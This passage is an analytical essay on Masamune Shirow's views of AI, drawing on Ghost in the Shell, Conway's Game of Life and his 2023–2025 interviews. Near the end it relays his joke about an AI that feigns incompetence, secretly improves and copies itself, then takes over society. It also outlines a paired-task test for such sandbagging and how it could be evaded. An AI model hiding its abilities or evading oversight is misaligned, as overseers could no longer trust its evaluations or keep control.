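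He did have a technical reason for choosing the neck. He suspected that a connection to nerves near the brain would be more efficient there and its heat easier to manage, and that the brain's folds would leave little room for implants.

### What he thinks the two volumes are about

Shirow told Young Magazine that the first volume of *The Ghost in the Shell* is about people who gain new functions through implants in the head. It leads up to "the first person ever with a functioning AI accompanying them". The AI runs on a network of micromachines, which runs on the nerves of the person's spine. *Man-Machine Interface* is about what happens next, as such people multiply, one person's condition becomes a general issue, and they all compete for position. He now thinks he probably should have given the second book different characters, a different setting and a different title.

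Shirow describes the merger here as an engineer might, without mentioning the angel or asking whether the Puppeteer is alive. He also uses the term "AI", which the Puppeteer rejects in the story. This might mean that he never accepted its claim to be a new form of life, or the term may only have been convenient, since he was summing up a whole book in translation some thirty years later. "Accompanying" is also odd, because it suggests two beings side by side, while in the manga the two combine and both change. It is surprising, too, that Kusanagi has a biological spine if her brain is her only natural organ, though perhaps he counts the top of the spinal cord as part of the brain. He admitted that he had failed a bit at showing the relationship between the brain and the micromachines clearly in pictures.

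Shirow told Young Magazine that the manga *Pandora in the Crimson Shell* covers the first half of the Puppeteer's history, until the Puppeteer begins to want to merge with Kusanagi. A project called *Glitch Witch* was to cover the second half, but it had gone dormant by 2023.

### The Game of Life

Shirow traces the framework of his fictional universe to the Game of Life, which the British mathematician John Conway devised in 1970. The player only sets up a starting pattern, and the rules determine everything after that. Shirow called it a "hands-off observational computer game", or an automatic generator of art, although the first players could use a board and counters instead of a computer.

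Gardner (1970), in *The fantastic combinations of John Conway's new solitaire game "life"*, introduced it to the public. The board is an endless grid, and each cell has eight neighbours, including the diagonal ones. The rules are:

- A counter with two or three neighbouring counters survives.
- A counter with four or more neighbours dies of overcrowding, and a counter with one or none dies of isolation.
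- An empty cell with exactly three neighbouring counters gets a new counter.

All births and deaths in a move happen at the same time.

Three counters sit in a horizontal row on an otherwise empty board. The middle counter has two neighbours and survives. Each end counter has only one neighbour, so both die. The empty cells directly above and below the middle counter each touch all three counters, so each gets a new counter. No other empty cell touches more than two, so after one move the row is vertical.

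On the second move, the top and bottom counters have one neighbour each and die, while the middle one survives again. The empty cells to its left and right touch three counters each, so they fill. This restores the horizontal row, and the pattern will switch between the two positions for ever. Conway called it a "blinker".

Other patterns are much harder to predict. According to Gardner, Conway chose the rules to make the population behave unpredictably. Conway followed one pattern of just five counters for 460 moves without learning how it would end. It settles down after 1,103 moves.

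Shirow takes from the Game of Life the idea that a few simple rules can produce a long and surprising history. He told Young Magazine that the theme of his whole universe is the wonder in "probability and logic". He was not aiming at tragedy, emotional payoffs or literary lessons. If anything, he said, the theme is the game's answer to the question of what will become of humanity. This fits well with his account of the two volumes, in which one person acquires an AI, then many people do, and conflicts follow without needing a villain.

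The comparison with the Game of Life has limits. The game has logic but no probability, because the same starting pattern always leads to the same result. Chance could come in only through the choice of that pattern, and Shirow does not explain what he means by "probability". Nobody can check whether a society full of people with built-in AIs would turn out as he drew it, the way anyone with a board can check a move in the game.

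His earlier statements do not quite agree with the 2023 interview either. In 1998 he told Schodt that travel is still necessary because somebody has to program a virtual world, so nothing in it is totally unpredictable. Yet Conway wrote the rules of the Game of Life and could not predict what five counters would do. Shirow's two views are compatible if he means that a program determines everything in advance, even when nobody can work out the result without running it. His denial that he teaches lessons is harder to accept, since he told Animerica that he intends to encourage minds "to not be one-sided".

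Shirow does not write the way the game runs, either. He decided what Kusanagi, the Puppeteer and the other characters would do, and let only the Fuchikoma act as if on their own. In Young Magazine, he credits this method to the manga artist Tetsuya Chiba. He found the Fuchikoma the easiest to draw.

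## What he said in 2025 about present and future AI

Shirow told Young Magazine in 2023 that his fictional universe was about what will become of humanity. In 2025 Nikkei Asia asked him by email what AI would do to real people. The article appeared during his Tokyo exhibition, which ran from 12 April to 17 August according to the Japanese department-store company PARCO. The article quotes some of his answers and only paraphrases others. This distinction matters most for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do, because the article paraphrases much of what he said about it.

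### An irreversible path

In Nikkei Asia's paraphrase, Shirow accepts that AI raises many concerns but thinks humanity has problems that are difficult to solve without it. He does not name these problems in the published answers. He said we have "already stepped onto an irreversible path where we must act and adapt", even though our capabilities are still lacking.

Shirow's claim that we need AI to solve problems is separate from his claim that the path is irreversible. Needing AI is a good reason to keep it, but people can give up things they need. Something else has to make the path irreversible, such as competition between countries, or skills that people lose once a machine does the work. Shirow does not name a cause, but his comparison of AI with the railway and the telephone suggests that he was thinking of dependence. Nobody decided that a modern city must have telephones, but it would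 now be very hard to run one without them.

Even if a society cannot turn back from a technology, some of its members may never adopt it. Shirow told Nikkei Asia that he uses neither social media nor smartphones, and he has made a living for over 40 years. The speed of adoption is not fixed either. He thinks AGI needs regulatory frameworks before society can adopt it widely, so he must believe that people still have some say in how it arrives, even if he told Schodt in 1998 that the law takes far longer than the public to accept a new technology.

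### From the railway to the Puppeteer

Shirow's main argument is that AI continues something people have done for a long time. He did not set it out in steps, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Railways, aeroplanes and telephones extended what people could do, and "that doesn't make us any less human".
2. People who use smartphones all the time are extending their abilities in the same way.
3. Kusanagi's merger with the Puppeteer is an "advanced functional enhancement", which "can be seen as the same thing" as using a smartphone.
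4. So the merger does not make Kusanagi any less human, and combining with AI would not make real people less human either.

The first two steps are easy to accept. The third is much harder because the Puppeteer, unlike a phone, has aims of its own. It seeks Kusanagi out, argues with her and wants the merger partly so that a single virus cannot destroy it. By merging, Kusanagi gains an ability, as someone who buys a phone does, but she also takes on a partner with its own plans.

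According to Nikkei Asia, Shirow had in mind both phones and the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. Companies usually design these algorithms to hold users' attention, so people already carry a device that partly serves a company's interests and affects what they think about. This makes the phone more like the Puppeteer, but the company still sets the algorithm's aims and can change them, whereas the Puppeteer's makers can no longer control what it wants.

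The directors who adapted Shirow's work disagree about which comparison suits real AI. In a March 2026 conversation in Pen, Kamiyama sees AI as a limited tool, which would put it closer to the phone. Oshii thinks it may develop its own modes of thought, in a sense like the Puppeteer. If Oshii is right, Shirow's third step gets weaker as AI improves.

The smartphone comparison fits the "accompanying" AI of his 2023 summary better than it fits the merger he drew, because a person can put a phone down but Kusanagi can no longer separate herself from the Puppeteer.

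Staying human is also different from staying the same person. A man who loses his memory and changes completely in character after a brain injury is as human as before, but his family may feel they have lost him. If Shirow's argument works, the being that comes out of the merger is human, but it may not be Kusanagi. Railways never raised this problem because travelling by train doesn't merge a passenger with someone else.

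### Six million years of humans

Shirow also suggested widening the word "human" to include every hominin, the line that runs from *Ardipithecus* around six million years ago to *Homo sapiens*. *Ardipithecus* was an ape-like animal with a brain roughly a quarter the size of ours. Scientists usually keep "human" for the genus *Homo*, which is less than half as old as the hominin line.

He said that if we accept this definition, the question is whether differences as large as those between *Ardipithecus* and us would still fall within what we call human if they kept arising in the future. He did not answer it. The definition makes "yes" a natural answer but also a less reassuring one, since a mother worried about what AI will do to her children would take little comfort in hearing that they will differ from her no more than she differs from *Ardipithecus*.

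The hominins also share a line of descent that does not include the Puppeteer. Each generation closely resembled its parents, and the large differences built up from small ones. A defender of Shirow could point to mitochondria, the parts of our cells that release energy from food. They descend from free-living bacteria that merged with the ancestors of our cells more than a billion years ago, and nobody thinks they make us less human. Mitochondria are probably the best precedent for the merger, better than the smartphone, although the bacteria had no minds.

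The headline "AI will not change humans" does not fit Shirow's remarks well. "AI will not make us less human" would be closer, though he left even that open in the long run. He said that earlier technologies had not made us less human, which is different from saying they had not changed us. He called the merger an enhancement, said we must adapt, and was willing to consider changes as great as those of six million years. He also joked that young people today seem like a "different species" to him.

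In Nikkei Asia's paraphrase, he said that whether the changes are good depends on what individuals decide and do. But he also described people as living in "a narrow realm of perception", made up largely of mistakes and delusions, however advanced their technology. Together the two remarks are rather gloomy, because people who misperceive most things will often decide badly. His note on the angel, which Kusanagi may only have imagined, shows the same doubt about perception.

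### Whose values a machine would have

Shirow was cautious about AGI. According to Nikkei Asia, he thought it still faced major hurdles, including getting an AI to recognise its own errors. Since 2025 this has become easier in subjects where there is a way to check the work. An AI can run a program it has written and see whether it fails, and proof-checking software can identify an invalid step. Recognising its own errors is a strict requirement for an AI, given Shirow's view of human perception.

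Shirow wondered how an AGI would answer "Is induced abortion ethically legitimate?" and whether it would accept certain countries' claims to territory. In Nikkei Asia's paraphrase, he argued that the answers will inevitably reflect the values of the AI's developers, which come from their companies, cultures and nations.

Developers can influence a model's answers by choosing the text it learns from, by training it further with people's ratings of its answers or written principles about how it should behave, and by blocking a subject altogether. Governments can influence the answers through the developers. Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer AI chatbots to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and to keep out content that undermines national unity. A company that obeys this rule cannot let its chatbot argue for Taiwan's independence. Shirow's prediction about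 territory was therefore already true in China when he made it.

Abortion is a less clear case. Opinion is divided within many countries and probably within many AI companies, so it is hard to predict a model's answer from its developer's nationality. Models are also trained on enormous amounts of text that nobody at the company wrote, and companies in different countries use much of the same text. Their models could therefore give the same answer more often than Shirow expected, or give answers that no developer chose. To find out, a researcher would have to ask each model the same question many times in several languages, because a single reply might be due to chance or to the language of the question.

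"Inevitably" seems justified, even though a model can set out both sides and leave the user to decide. This works quite well in conversation, but less well in the situation that worried Shirow, where society relies on computers to make social decisions. A program that decides whether a public insurer pays for an abortion has to approve or refuse the payment, and one that stamps customs forms has to put the disputed island in one country or the other. Even in conversation, a balanced answer involves a judgement, because people who consider the matter settled will object to hearing it treated as open.

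Shirow said that the greatest risk, if human-like AI arrives, is "whether fundamental universal values can be upheld fairly and justly". The reporter adds that Shirow was thinking of the religious, philosophical, ideological and political interests that affect how people develop and use AI. He did not list the universal values, and a list would not settle his own example, the abortion debate. Most people on both sides value human life and a person's control over her own body, but they disagree about when a life begins to count and which value should take priority, so an AI could hold every value on the list and still have to take a side.

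"Fairly and justly" may be the more useful part of his remark. People who disagree about abortion can still agree that a computer should treat two women in the same position alike, that its decisions should come with reasons, and that somebody should be able to overrule them. Such rules limit the power of whoever built the machine, even if they don't settle the moral question. They would also fit his wish for regulatory frameworks, though he did not describe any.

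He was not hopeful that the people building AI could steer it. He predicted that AGI would develop "regardless of rationality, preferences, professional ethics" or what its engineers intend. This looks inconsistent with his claim that AI's answers will reflect the developers' values. He can hold both views if he thinks companies and governments influence the product more than any individual engineer does. The Chinese rule works this way. But his prediction could also mean that AI will develop in directions nobody intends, in which case nobody's values would explain the result.

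His best-known line from the interview, "What's more frightening than AI is human beings themselves", fits the first reading better. It also matches what he told Schodt in 1998, that technology is a problem only in how people use it. The line is less persuasive about an AI with aims of its own, because people would not be the only ones deciding how it is used.

### The AI that pretends to be incompetent

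Nikkei Asia also asked whether an AI could become aware of itself or have something like a ghost. Shirow joked that such an AI might "feign incompetence". It would secretly improve itself, copy its code across the internet and wait while people kept upgrading its abilities, its power supply and the automation around it. Once it could reproduce without human help, it could come out of hiding and perhaps take control of society.

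He added that this might be better than an AI quietly giving up on humanity and killing itself in despair. He was joking, so the story shouldn't be cited as his forecast, but the joke is well made because each step has a reason. An AI that runs on computers needs people to supply electricity and replace broken parts, so it would be foolish to reveal itself before machines could do those jobs. The Puppeteer, by contrast, announces that it is alive while the people listening still have power over it, and then has to ask for help.

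The despairing AI is harder to explain because, unlike the Puppeteer and the AI in hiding, it does not want to go on existing. It would also need something like feelings, while the AI in hiding needs only a goal and patience. Shirow may simply have wanted a darker punchline, but the idea does fit his remark about how frightening humans are, since in this version the machine cannot bear them.

Part of the joke is that nobody could disprove it, because an AI hiding its abilities gives the same poor answers as one that lacks them. A tester can get around this by changing the circumstances while keeping the difficulty the same, since a real lack of ability should show up either way. For instance, the tester could give an AI two equally hard programming tasks, describing one as research on controlling AI and the other as research to make AI more capable. If the AI did much worse on the first over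 many pairs, a lack of ability would not explain the gap. Shirow's AI could still avoid detection by doing equally badly on both.

### Exoskeletons and robots for disasters

Shirow was more down to earth in his April 2025 interview with the *Yomiuri Shimbun*. In the extracts in *Ghost In The Shell Creator Prefers The Sequel Film Over The Original*, he describes the brain and body as a single unit, in which the brain dominates some control systems and the body dominates others, such as the adrenal glands and spinal reflexes. He says people can lose or replace some parts, and gives the example of the appendix, which surgeons used to remove quite often. He calls the whole arrangement "complex and mysterious".

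This answer is the closest he came in 2025 to addressing what a ghost needs. The adrenal glands release hormones that make a frightened person's heart race, so a brain moved into a machine without them might not feel fear in the same way. His answer agrees with the Ghost in the Shell Wiki's definition, in which an artificial body has to imitate the signals of the missing organs. It also slightly weakens the smartphone comparison, because a full artificial body replaces the glands and reflexes that a phone leaves alone.

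He denied inventing the idea of swapping bodies, and credited Stanisław Lem and Shōtarō Ishinomori's manga *Cyborg 009*. If he meant Lem's "Are You There, Mr. Jones?", the choice is apt. In that story, a racing driver has had so much of his body replaced after accidents that the manufacturer of the parts claims to own him. Kusanagi fears something similar when she imagines her maker coming to recall her. The Polish title means "Do You Exist, Mr. Jones?", which a rough translation could easily turn into "Are You Alive?"

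Shirow thought that the main uses of cybernetics were medical and military, and that measures against ageing might become more important. But he considered it more realistic to develop simple powered exoskeletons (frames that a person wears for extra strength) and remote-controlled robots for disaster sites. He added that something was "increasing year by year", but it is unclear from the translation whether he meant the disasters or the robots. He had lost his house in the Kobe earthquake, so he knew from experience how useful such machines could be. A person controls both kinds of machine, either from inside the frame or remotely, so neither needs a mind of its own.

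Neither the published English extracts of this interview nor the summary in AnimeNew's *Ghost in the Shell* contains the warning about AI that some headlines attributed to Shirow. The summary covers Oshii's films and the manga, anime and game proposals that Shirow has never managed to publish. The headline writers may have misremembered what he told Nikkei Asia about human beings.

He was not worried that real AI would make stories like his obsolete. He told Nikkei Asia that some of Jules Verne's science fiction had come true, often in a more refined form than Verne imagined, and that this had not ended the genre. He has several unreleased story drafts, each longer than 100,000 Japanese characters.

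Shirow is not known to have commented publicly on AI in 2026. Loveridge's interview that spring has Shirow's name in its title, but the producer Sakita gives the answers. On 1 May a reader complained on the site's forum that this felt like bait.
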